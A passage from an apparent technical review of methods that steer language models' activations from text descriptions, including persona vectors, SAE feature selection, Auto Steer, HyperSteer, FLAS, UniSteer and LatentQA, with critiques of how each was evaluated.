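Using the true topic labels to remove the topic direction brought the score back to 0.583. A method that did not need topic labels reached 0.543. Such corrections require some examples that have the trait without the unwanted property, or the reverse. If every supportive text is long and every dismissive one is short, a system cannot determine from the examples whether the user asked for supportiveness or length.

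A safer design has the model answer the same questions in both groups, so that differences in topic cancel out. The instructions for the two groups can still differ in more than the target trait. For truthfulness, Venkatesh and Kurapath contrast asking the model to summarize an event accurately with asking it to make up plausible details about the event. A model that makes up details when asked is following instructions, so the resulting vector may separate reporting from fiction without capturing much about honesty.

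Sorting a model's own answers into good and bad can introduce a similar problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If most of the failures belong to one of those two classes, the difference between successes and failures will largely encode a preference for the other answer. Adding that difference to the model's activations can produce more correct answers of one kind without improving the model's reasoning.

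### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the paired design in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their pipeline takes a trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write system prompts to elicit the trait, others to elicit its opposite, questions that might bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring it.

The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt. An LLM judge scores the responses against the rubric, and the pipeline discards those that don't follow their system prompt. It averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then subtracts the average for the opposite-trait responses from the average for the trait responses.

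The filter removes obvious failures, such as a curt reply written under an instruction to be warm. But it can't correct a narrow definition of the trait, because the same model generates both the rubric and the instructions. If that definition reduces empathy to validating feelings, the instructions will call for validation, the filter will keep the responses that contain it, and validation will raise the final score. A high score would show that the pipeline is internally consistent, but not that it captures what the user meant by empathy.

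Changing the model that writes the prompts is a partial check. *PERSONA* (2026), which uses a similar pipeline for personality traits, did this for vectors applied to Llama-3-8B. Performance on a personality benchmark held up even when small open models wrote the prompts, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model to write them. Different language models may share a stereotype, though, which swapping them would not reveal.

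The pipeline has worked best on exaggerated traits. Chen and colleagues showed it working on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength in steps from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10.

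Empathy in a clinical setting was natural in both models. The traits that steering raised most in Qwen were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment, which is an unhealthy blurring of boundaries between clinician and patient. In gpt-oss, the top five included hyperbole, excessive validation and sycophancy. Someone who asks these models for more empathy may therefore find that exaggerated forms of it are much easier to produce.

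The scale partly explains this pattern, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points. A high baseline means that the judge scored the model near the maximum, but a user may still want more empathy. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may not be specific to the trait.

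Steering toward one trait can also suppress another. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once, each at full strength, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67, one stayed strong while the other fell more than 20 points below its level when steered alone. In the remaining 40, all pairs of steerable traits, both fell by more than 20 points. Descriptions that name more than one quality may therefore be harder to satisfy, although lower strengths might have worked better. A system that derives one vector from the whole description avoids adding two.

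### Describing a trait and acting on it

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a vector can capture how a trait sounds without producing the matching behaviour. They built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and added them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each steered model filled in two questionnaires about its personality and willingness to take risks. It also played two games in which turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further increased both the reward and the chance of losing.

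An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Five of the nine methods started from descriptions of a kind of person, and one of those five followed the persona-vector recipe. Across four models and two tests of each type, the five methods changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases and game play in none of 40, so a model steered with these vectors would describe itself as a risk-taker but play much as before.

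Two further methods compared situations in the games where the model took more risk with those where it took less. These methods changed play in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on the questionnaires. Their effects on play were also narrow, with only 7% carrying over from one game to the other.

The last two methods used instructions for a particular game, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. They changed play in 11 of 16 tests and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32, but only 32% of the effect on play remained after the researchers removed directions associated with surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. That figure may understate the intended effect, because players take risks in the card game by choosing more cards, and Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the cues may be part of the intended policy.

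Empathy may not work the same way as risk-taking, but the experiment shows a failure that the persona-vector rubric could miss. A vector built from descriptions of a supportive person might make a model talk like one without making it more likely to ask the student whether her tutor knew about her father.

### A feature's label and its effect

Searching for features by label avoids the need to generate examples, but a label may not describe how a feature affects the model's output. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the company labelled the features in its Llama 3 SAE by collecting texts that activated each one and asking Claude what they had in common. It then checked the labels by testing whether a model could use them to pick out texts that activated the feature. Both steps examined the inputs that activate a feature, and neither tested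 how turning it up changes what the model writes.

When Goodfire tried steering with features, some worked reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suggested that a concept may be spread over several layers, so that an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it and later layers compute the rest unchanged.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They projected each feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it points toward most strongly. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the highest-ranked token on the list gained in rank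 and probability.

A feature in layer 8 of one model had an input score of 0.82, because it responded to the word "primary", but its output score was almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone who looked for a "hair" feature by checking which texts activate each feature might well have missed this one.

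Across 100 random features from every layer, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in later ones, but few features had both. Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of expected tokens per steered text, from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

The headline two- to threefold improvement on AxBench compares the filtered features with scores published in the AxBench paper. The unfiltered features already scored well above those figures when Arad and colleagues ran them. Compared with that run, the best filter raised the score by a smaller factor, about 1.9 at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, so the higher average doesn't help a user who wants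 one of those concepts.

Choosing features by testing their effects is still clearly better than choosing them by their activations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Auto Steer can have the same problem, because a feature can distinguish two groups of texts without causing the difference between them. Auto Steer's optimisation step may correct some of these mistakes by giving ineffective features little weight.

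A feature can pass a filter and still be hard to use. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects the 300 features active most often on task prompts compared with neutral ones, then drops any that barely change the model's next-token probabilities. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of the features still did not respond as required within the range of strengths tested, compared with 2.7% in another layer.

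The output score is also meant to find features that affect the output, but it could favour shallow steering when the goal is a behaviour. A feature scores highly if it promotes particular tokens, which makes sense if the goal is to write about hair. If the goal is empathy, a feature that promotes "sorry" and "heartbreaking" could score highly, while one that makes the model connect the hospital visit to the exam might promote no consistent set of words and so fail the test.

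Better labels can help when someone has already labelled suitable text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, then filtered the features by output score. On AxBench, the selected features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, though prompting still did better. However, tags such as "baseball" name topics, and there is no comparable supply of posts tagged for the kind of support the student needs.

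An answer key can also help correct for misleading labels. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue had Claude name ten strategies for a type of question, then searched the labels of Goodfire's 8B SAE for two features per strategy. An optimiser tried 100 settings of the 20 features and kept those with which the model answered the most training questions correctly. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the resulting models beat the unsteered one and generalised much better than models steered with 20 random features, so the labels carried useful information. Gains were less consistent on logical inference and small on classifying product reviews. Because the optimiser scored each setting by its correct answers, it could weaken or reverse any feature whose label had misled the search. Empathy has no answer key, so the optimiser would have to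 use a judge's scores instead.

### What happened when researchers tested Auto Steer

Sprejer and colleagues gave Auto Steer 14 descriptions of behaviour, ranging from "concise and direct" to "misleading and ambiguous". They tested each on 171 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, taking three at random from each of its 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under four conditions: with no request for the behaviour, with the description in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. This produced 9,576 responses per model, each with written reasoning before the answer.

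GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from 1 to 5 for the described behaviour and, separately, for coherence. The researchers checked the answers against the key.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B | Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
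| 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B | Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Anyone who looked only at the behaviour scores would choose Auto Steer over prompting for both models. On the 8B model, that choice would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points and the coherence score by more than half. The drops were smaller on the larger model, but its accuracy still fell by 13 points.

The averages also hide large differences between goals. Exam answers are already formal, so the unsteered models scored 4.9 for being professional and had little room to improve. For "humorous" they scored 1.0, the minimum. Steering toward humour and other emotional or creative goals typically raised the score to between 4 and 5. But under "humorous" steering, the 8B model's accuracy was 32% and its average coherence was 1.4. More than half of those responses must have received the rubric's lowest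 coherence rating, which is for text that is not a good-faith attempt to respond, such as random words.

A user who wanted humour might accept some loss of accuracy, but the loss is much harder to excuse when the goal is "educational and accessible". With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy on that goal fell from 66% to 25%, with a coherence of 1.7. Random guessing would also get about 25% on questions with four options, but the researchers counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, so the figure may understate the model's ability. Adding the description to the prompt alongside Auto Steer brought accuracy back up to 51%. The 70B model reached 62% with Auto Steer alone.

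The judge could detect the damage, since it gave the low coherence scores. The damage did not affect the behaviour score because Sprejer and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o-mini to write criteria only about the description. Keeping the scores separate is useful for research because it shows which quality changed, but it becomes a problem when a system chooses its interventions by the behaviour score alone.

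Adding coherence to the score may not be enough to catch factual errors, as Goodfire's own demonstration shows. The company increased the strength of a pirate feature in Llama 3.3 70B and asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy, while Claude judged whether each reply was coherent and pirate-like. The style changed fully at a strength of around 0.5. Most of the facts were still right at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1, where distances and speeds were converted to nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the reply still scored highly.

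The same demonstration casts some doubt on how Sprejer and colleagues interpret their results. They describe the loss of accuracy as a fundamental trade-off in this kind of steering, but they tested only Auto Steer's default strength. In the demonstration, the pirate feature had already produced the style at a strength of 0.6, with little loss of accuracy. That was one feature and one question, so it doesn't prove that a good setting exists for "educational", but testing a single strength can't rule one out, a limit Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge. They also emphasise that less coherent responses were less accurate, but the correlation was about 0.3, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was correct.

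The comparison with prompting is also less informative than it looks, because the prompt apparently did almost nothing. On the 70B model, adding the description to the prompt raised the behaviour score by 0.02 on average, or about 0.3 points in total across 14 descriptions, when "humorous" alone had room to rise by 4. The model may have prioritised the instructions for answering the exam question. A more forceful prompt might have matched Auto Steer's behaviour score, possibly with some loss of accuracy too.

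Exam questions have answer keys, which made the harm to accuracy easy to measure. They are a poor setting for judging empathy or humour, but Sprejer and colleagues argue that real deployments often demand a style that doesn't suit the task. The results are good evidence that Auto Steer's default settings harm problem-solving in these two models, but weaker evidence about the behaviours themselves. Nobody compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings, so a 5 for humour shows only that the response met criteria GPT-4o-mini had written.

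## Networks trained to produce the intervention directly

Auto Steer and the persona-vector pipeline start from scratch for each description. A network trained on thousands of descriptions learns during training how to turn a description into an intervention, so its training data determine which intervention a phrase like "be empathetic and supportive" produces.

Two such systems, HyperSteer and FLAS, learn from the same dataset, from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Its descriptions are about 16,000 text labels of SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "proper nouns and names". For each description, Wu, Arora and colleagues drew 72 instructions from a large pool and had GPT-4o-mini work the described concept into its answers. The networks learn to make a steered model reproduce these answers.

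### HyperSteer

HyperSteer's hypernetwork H takes the user's prompt x and the description s and returns a steering vector:

H(x, s) = Δ.

The system adds Δ to the layer 20 residual stream at every token. H starts as a copy of the Gemma model it will steer, with a small extra network on the end that turns the activation of the description's last token into Δ. Training changes the weights of H but not those of the steered model.

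The loss is the cross-entropy of the target response y under the steered model:

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; h + Δ).

The steered model predicts each token of the target from the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Giving the target token a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss, while giving it 0.5 adds 0.69. Training adjusts H so that Δ raises these probabilities.

Sun and colleagues compared three architectures for H, which differ in their inputs. The first reads only the description, so it returns the same vector for every prompt. The second reads the description and the prompt as a single text. The third reads the description and, at each of its layers, uses cross-attention to read the activations that the prompt produced in the steered model. It is a simplified version of HyperDAS, an earlier hypernetwork for interpreting models.

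The table gives their scores on 500 descriptions used to train H and on 500 held-out descriptions. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, held-out | 9B, seen | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Description and prompt as one text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
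| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

On held-out concepts, the best version of HyperSteer scored about 0.15 below prompting on both models. It matched prompting only on descriptions it had trained on. Prompting was a demanding baseline because GPT-4o-mini wrote a tailored prompt for each description. HyperSteer did beat ReFT-r1, the best steering method in AxBench, even though ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for each description it is tested on. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630 on the two models.

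Much of the improvement came from letting the vector depend on the prompt, which raised the held-out score on the 2B model from 0.373 to 0.608. That fits the earlier evidence that a single fixed vector often can't produce the right change on every prompt.

Sun and colleagues trained versions of HyperSteer on anything from ten descriptions to the full 16,000, and each doubling raised the held-out score by a roughly constant amount. Training also took less computation per description as the dataset grew. A ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations per description, while the number HyperSteer needs to reach the same loss falls towards 88 trillion. Their fitted curve implies that HyperSteer starts to need fewer operations per description than ReFT-r1 at around 300 descriptions.

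### Copying vectors that already work

Sun and colleagues also trained the description-only version without giving it any text to imitate. They took the vector Δ* that ReFT-r1 had already learned for each description and trained H to reproduce it, using the loss

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖².

If Δ* is (1, 0) and H returns (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the squared distance is 0.4, so the loss is (1 − 0.8) + 0.4 = 0.6. After one pass through the data, training H to copy Δ* scored 0.511 on seen descriptions and 0.375 on held-out ones, while training it on the target responses scored 0.517 and 0.340. The test covered only ten descriptions, so these differences are too small to favour either method.

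It is somewhat surprising that copying works, because many vectors can produce similar behaviour, and this loss penalises a vector that works equally well but points in a different direction from ReFT-r1's. If ReFT-r1 had learned an arbitrary one of these vectors each time, H could not have predicted the vector for a new description. The result suggests that the vector ReFT-r1 learns depends on the description in a fairly regular way. It doesn't suggest that the target responses, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, are unimportant, because H learned from them indirectly through ReFT-r1's vectors.

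Wu and colleagues had tried something similar, fine-tuning a small Gemma model to predict ReFT-r1 vectors from descriptions. When used to steer towards held-out concepts, the predicted vectors scored 0.415 on the 2B model and 0.466 on the 9B model, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors trained directly. They detected whether a text contained the concept almost as well as the trained vectors, scoring 0.945 and 0.965 against 0.965 and 0.966 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A predicted vector can therefore be good at detecting a concept but noticeably worse than a trained one at producing it, much as some SAE features respond to a concept without causing the model to express it.

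### FLAS: several small moves

HyperSteer adds one vector to the activations. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced this with a series of smaller moves, each of which depends on where the last one ended. Their system, FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering), trains a network v(h, t, c) called a velocity field. Given the current activation h, the time t and the description c, it returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. Following the velocity for a total flow time T, in N equal steps, gives

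hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c).

This is Euler's method for following a path. Suppose the activation has two numbers and that, for some description, the velocity is always (2, first number of h). With T = 1.5 and N = 3, each step lasts 0.5:

| Step | Activation before | Velocity | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| 3 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

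The path curves because the second number grows faster as the first increases. A single step of length 1.5 would end at (3, 0) and miss the change in the second number. The total change also depends on the starting point. From (2, 0), three steps of the same length end at (5, 4.5), a change of (3, 4.5) instead of (3, 1.5). Ordinary additive steering is the special case in which the velocity never changes, and T then corresponds to α.

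Changing T generally changes the direction of the intervention as well as its strength. Halving T to 0.75 in the example gives (1.5, 0.375), which is half the change in the first number but only a quarter of the change in the second. Strength and direction would be exactly separate only if the paths were straight. Jin and colleagues describe flow time as separating the two, but their measurements show that the paths bend. Lowering T to get a milder effect may therefore also produce a somewhat different one.

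FLAS trains on the same target responses with the same kind of cross-entropy loss. Each training step uses a random T between 0.5 and 2 so that users can vary T later. The loss also includes a diversity penalty of 0.1 times the average cosine similarity between the final-step velocities for different descriptions in the same batch. If two descriptions have velocities (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.08, but it would be zero if the velocities were orthogonal.

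The penalty stops the network from pushing every activation the same way early in training, when the cross-entropy loss barely distinguishes one description from another. But the penalty doesn't depend on meaning, so it pushes "empathetic" and "compassionate" apart just as it does "empathetic" and "Java interfaces". Only the cross-entropy loss can keep near-synonyms close.

### How well FLAS scores

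On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. The network that computes the velocity is small, with 98 million parameters for the 2B model compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion. But it has to run for every token, which slows generation by a factor of about 1.5 on the 2B model and 1.4 on the 9B model.

The ablations, in which Jin and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, used the 2B model and held-out concepts:

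| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system (three steps) | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No access to the description | 0.109 |

The last row shows that nearly all of the effect comes from the description. Using several steps clearly helps, but three are enough. The diversity penalty matters more when users set T beyond its training range. At T = 4, the fluency rating was about 0.2 out of 2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it, so even the full system produced fairly poor text at that setting.

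FLAS's lead over prompting is large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on the 9B model, which is too small to rely on. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which used other held-out concepts, but tested FLAS on 100 concepts of their own. They also let responses run to 256 tokens, twice the limit in AxBench, which leaves more room for the concept to appear. When they tried five different sets of 100 concepts on the 2B model, the average score ranged from 0.994 to 1.023, a wider gap than FLAS's lead on the 9B model.

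Both systems performed worse than prompting in an independent test. Yang and colleagues trained them on 500 descriptions, with target responses written by the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested them on 50 of those descriptions. GPT-4o-mini was again the judge. The table shows the improvement over the unsteered model on English prompts. DeepSeek wrote the tailored prompt for each description, while the fixed prompt is a one-sentence template with the description inserted.

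| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.85 |

On the 2B model the two systems did about as well as the fixed prompt, and on the 9B model they did worse. This doesn't refute the original FLAS result, because the test used only 500 training descriptions and the original used 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, FLAS overtook prompting on held-out concepts only between 1,900 and 5,500 training descriptions. The test shows that FLAS's advantage depends on a large training set, but not how much it also depended on having GPT-4o-mini write the target responses.

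### High-scoring answers with invented facts

Jin and colleagues published six examples in which FLAS outscored prompting. They present all six as successes, but some would be failures for most users.

In one example, the description was "numerical references or identifiers" and the user asked which of Nietzsche's ideas still influence modern culture. The steered model replied that these ideas can be expressed through the "High-Impact-Recall-Source (HIRS) framework", which doesn't exist, and offered "A10B5" as a sample rating. When asked why stars are hard to see in cities, the model, steered with the same description, cited $1,200 in environmental damage and 181,000 artificial lights, a count it attributed to a US government agency.

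In another example, the description was about communication tips, and a programmer asked when to use == and when to use .equals() to compare strings in Java. The steered reply compared the problem to a conversation in which someone overlooks the other person's intentions. Its advice on when to use .equals() was muddled, although the unsteered model had explained the difference clearly.

All three replies scored 1.20, which is above FLAS's held-out average. The unsteered and prompted replies scored zero because the judge found no trace of the concept. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FLAS invented the Nietzsche framework, but they count the reply as satisfying the description. It does in a narrow sense, since it is full of numerical identifiers, but someone who asks for numbers in an answer about philosophy presumably wants them to refer to something.

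### UniSteer: learning which activations fit a description

HyperSteer and FLAS learn from the probability that the steered model gives to a target text. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network on activations alone. They collected about 270,000 texts with labels such as "Be helpful", ran the model on each one and recorded its activations over the response. They then used a method called flow matching to train the network on what activations look like for each label.

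Each training example pairs a recorded activation a₁ with random noise a₀. A straight line joins the two, and at time t the point on it is

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁.

The velocity along this line is a₁ − a₀. If the noise is (1, −1) and the activation is (3, 3), the velocity is (2, 4) and the halfway point is (2, 1). The network receives (2, 1), the time 0.5 and the label, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and (2, 4). Many such lines pass close to any given point, so the network learns an average velocity there. Following these averages from random noise leads to an activation typical of the label, and in this sense the network has learned a distribution of activations conditioned on text.

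To steer, UniSteer starts from the model's current activation and runs the flow partway back towards noise, using a description of the current behaviour. It then runs the flow forward again using a description of the desired behaviour. Going further back removes more of the original activation and so allows a larger change.

The proxy here is whether an activation resembles those the model had while reading text with the right label. Training does not measure what the model writes after the edit. As with Auto Steer, the result also depends on whether the texts labelled as supportive offer more than condolences.

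The approach is attractive for goals with several parts. When Zeng and colleagues added two trait vectors at once, one or both traits often weakened. UniSteer instead combines all the requirements into one description and computes one edit. Shi and colleagues tested this on prompts with up to five or up to ten requirements, such as including a certain phrase exactly once. A program checked each response and passed it only if it met every requirement the program could check.

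| Model | Up to 5, unsteered | Up to 5, UniSteer | Up to 10, unsteered | Up to 10, UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.85% | 14.66% | 5.62% | 6.83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.04% | 12.85% | 5.02% | 6.63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.49% | 21.49% | 10.44% | 13.05% |

The requirements stayed in the prompt throughout, so the table shows that steering adds little to prompting. The percentages are consistent with a test of 498 prompts, which would make the largest gain 13 extra responses. In every case, at least 78% of the steered responses still failed. Shi and colleagues also tuned how strongly the edit follows the description separately for each model and test, but someone with a new goal would have no such test to tune on.

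UniSteer can vary its edits sensibly by token position, which additive steering can't do. When the description required the response to start with a given phrase, the edits to the first few tokens pointed towards a separately computed "start with" direction much more than later edits did.

These requirements usefully complement AxBench because a program can check them exactly, without a judge. Results on them therefore provide little evidence about empathy, which no program can check this way.

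### What imitating a response favours

HyperSteer and FLAS learn whichever intervention fitting the description makes GPT-4o-mini's responses most probable. The instructions given to GPT-4o-mini are therefore part of the goal, although the user never sees them. The AxBench template, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, calls for a response that relates to the concept, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The Nietzsche reply comes close to meeting that instruction.

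The template also includes an instruction for GPT-4o-mini to avoid words from the description where possible. This is a sensible safeguard against the crudest kind of shallow steering, in which the model repeats the label, but it doesn't prevent subtler kinds, such as using stock phrases that don't contain the word "empathetic".

The loss favours common phrases because it adds up over tokens. Suppose the target response to the student opens with ten tokens of condolence and later begins a question about her tutor with the word "Did". The unsteered model gives each opening token a probability of 0.2 and "Did" a probability of 0.05. One vector raises each opening token to 0.5, and another raises only "Did" to 0.5.

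| Intervention | Loss on ten opening tokens | Loss on "Did" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| More condolence | 6.9 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| More questions | 16.1 | 0.7 | 16.8 |

The condolence vector reduces the loss four times as much, although most people would value the question more. The rest of the question hardly affects the comparison, because once the model has received "Did your tutor know about your" from the target, it can predict "father" without any steering. A vector that produced both the condolence and the question would have the lowest loss, so the objective does reward useful questions, but it gives little weight to the point at which the model begins one.

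This assumes that the target response contains such a question, but the AxBench responses probably wouldn't. The instructions come from general collections of questions, coding problems and school mathematics. One asks why some people choose private schools over public ones. If the description were "be empathetic and supportive", GPT-4o-mini would have to work empathy into an answer about schools, even though the question doesn't involve anyone in difficulty. The multiple-choice questions used to test Auto Steer had the same limitation, but here it would affect training as well as evaluation.

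A network trained to imitate target responses also learns whatever else those responses have in common. HyperSteer and FLAS have no contrasting texts to cancel out these shared properties, so matching GPT-4o-mini's usual tone, length and formatting reduces the loss, as does expressing the concept.

Some evidence suggests that this matters. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B predicted GPT-4o-mini's responses less well than its own, so there was a difference in style to learn. When they used Gemma's own responses as targets instead, steering scores were lower. They suggest that Gemma's responses may have been worse, or that GPT-4o-mini, as judge, may have favoured its own style.

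For every description Jin and colleagues plotted, the activation on FLAS's learned path first moved in a shared direction and only then turned towards a region specific to that description. The shared movement could be a general push towards GPT-4o-mini's way of writing, or towards bringing an extra topic into the answer. The diversity penalty may also contribute, since it separates descriptions only at the last step and lets the earlier steps coincide. Jin and colleagues interpret the turn as evidence about the geometry of activations, but they didn't test these other explanations.

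### Held-out concepts from the same list

A good score on held-out concepts shows that the network can do more than recall interventions it learned in training. It can turn a description it has never seen into an intervention specific to that description, and that intervention makes the concept appear in responses to new prompts. On the 2B model, FLAS scored almost as well on held-out concepts (1.015) as on seen ones (1.025).

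That small gap could mean that FLAS generalises very well, or that the held-out concepts were not very new. Jin and colleagues removed 500 descriptions at random from a list of about 16,000 that contains many near-duplicates. Wu and colleagues give five examples from one cluster, including "terms related to programming errors and error handling" and "error messages and exceptions in code related to server or network operations". If one of these is held out, the others probably remain in the training set.

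The scaling results have the same ambiguity. Adding descriptions may teach the network to interpret language more generally, but it also makes each held-out concept more likely to have a close relative in the training set. Researchers could separate these explanations by holding out a whole cluster of related concepts, such as everything to do with error messages, and testing on that.

The list also covers a narrow range of goals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its labels tend to describe particular words and tokens and often miss more abstract ideas. Sun and colleagues call the descriptions' limited scope a key weakness of their work and suggest collecting better ones from people. Most of the labels name something a text can contain, whereas "be empathetic and supportive" describes how to treat someone. A network may be able to handle both, but success on more labels of the first kind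 is weak evidence that it can handle the second.

Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS for Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts. The method therefore isn't specific to Gemma, but this test used the same descriptions, target responses and judge.

UniSteer offers slightly better evidence of transfer to a different source. Most of its tests use the same collections as its training data, but one uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers. On all three models, UniSteer raised the share of answers that a judge model rated both truthful and informative, with the largest gain from 54% to 71%. But its training labels included related traits such as hallucination, so the wording of the goal and the questions were new, though the goal itself was less new.

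In the AxBench tests, only the description and the prompt are new. The target responses for training came from a template that requires the concept to appear, and the judge's rating also depends on whether it appears. A network that has learned to insert almost any named topic will therefore score well on a new one. For a goal such as "use legal terminology", this ability may be most of what the user wants. For the student with the exam on Friday, it could produce sympathetic phrases around generic advice, and the held-out score would not show this problem.

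## Steering through models that translate between activations and text

The networks in HyperSteer and FLAS turn words into changes to a model's activations. Other researchers have trained language models to translate activations into words, mainly so that people can find out what information a model is using. These translators can also help with steering if a system searches for activations that make the translator give a desired answer, or if a person edits the translator's text and converts the edit into a steering vector. With either method, translation errors make the intervention less accurate.

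### Steering toward a desired answer

In *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. The decoder starts as a copy of the target. Activations from a middle layer of the target replace part of the decoder's input, and a question in ordinary text follows them.

To create training data, Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview write dialogues in which an instruction, such as "speak like a pirate", changes how the assistant replies to a later message. o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about the assistant in each dialogue, giving 16,732 examples. The decoder learns to give each correct answer a high probability. In some examples it receives activations only from the text after the instruction, so it can't answer correctly just by decoding the instruction's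 words.

To steer, Pan and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and change the activations. For a question q and a desired answer a, the loss on an activation h is

L(h) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | h, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where p is the decoder's probability for each token of the answer. This is the same kind of loss as HyperSteer's, but here it measures how well the decoder predicts a statement about the model. Each step moves the activation a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

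h ← h − η∇L(h).

The decoder generates the desired answers. The target model first receives the goal as a prompt, such as "Please speak like a pirate." The decoder takes the resulting activations and generates answers to 15 fixed questions, including "What is the assistant like?" The target model then runs on ordinary instructions without that prompt, and the loss measures how far the decoder is from giving the same 15 answers.

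Repeating this optimisation for every new prompt would be slow, so Pan and colleagues propagate the gradient one stage further back, into a LoRA on the target model's early and middle layers. This changes the model's weights, lightly retraining it towards a goal defined on activations.

This procedure needs only a short description from the user, but it replaces that description with the decoder's account of how the model responds to it. For the goal of avoiding stereotypes, the decoder produced phrases such as "open-minded" and "neutral". For "be empathetic and supportive", it would probably produce words like "warm" and "caring", which don't rule out stock condolences.

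### How the steered models behaved

The goal of the main control experiment was to reduce bias in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the people described as alcoholics live in trailer parks or mansions. The table shows the average gap between the two sentences' log-likelihoods and how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

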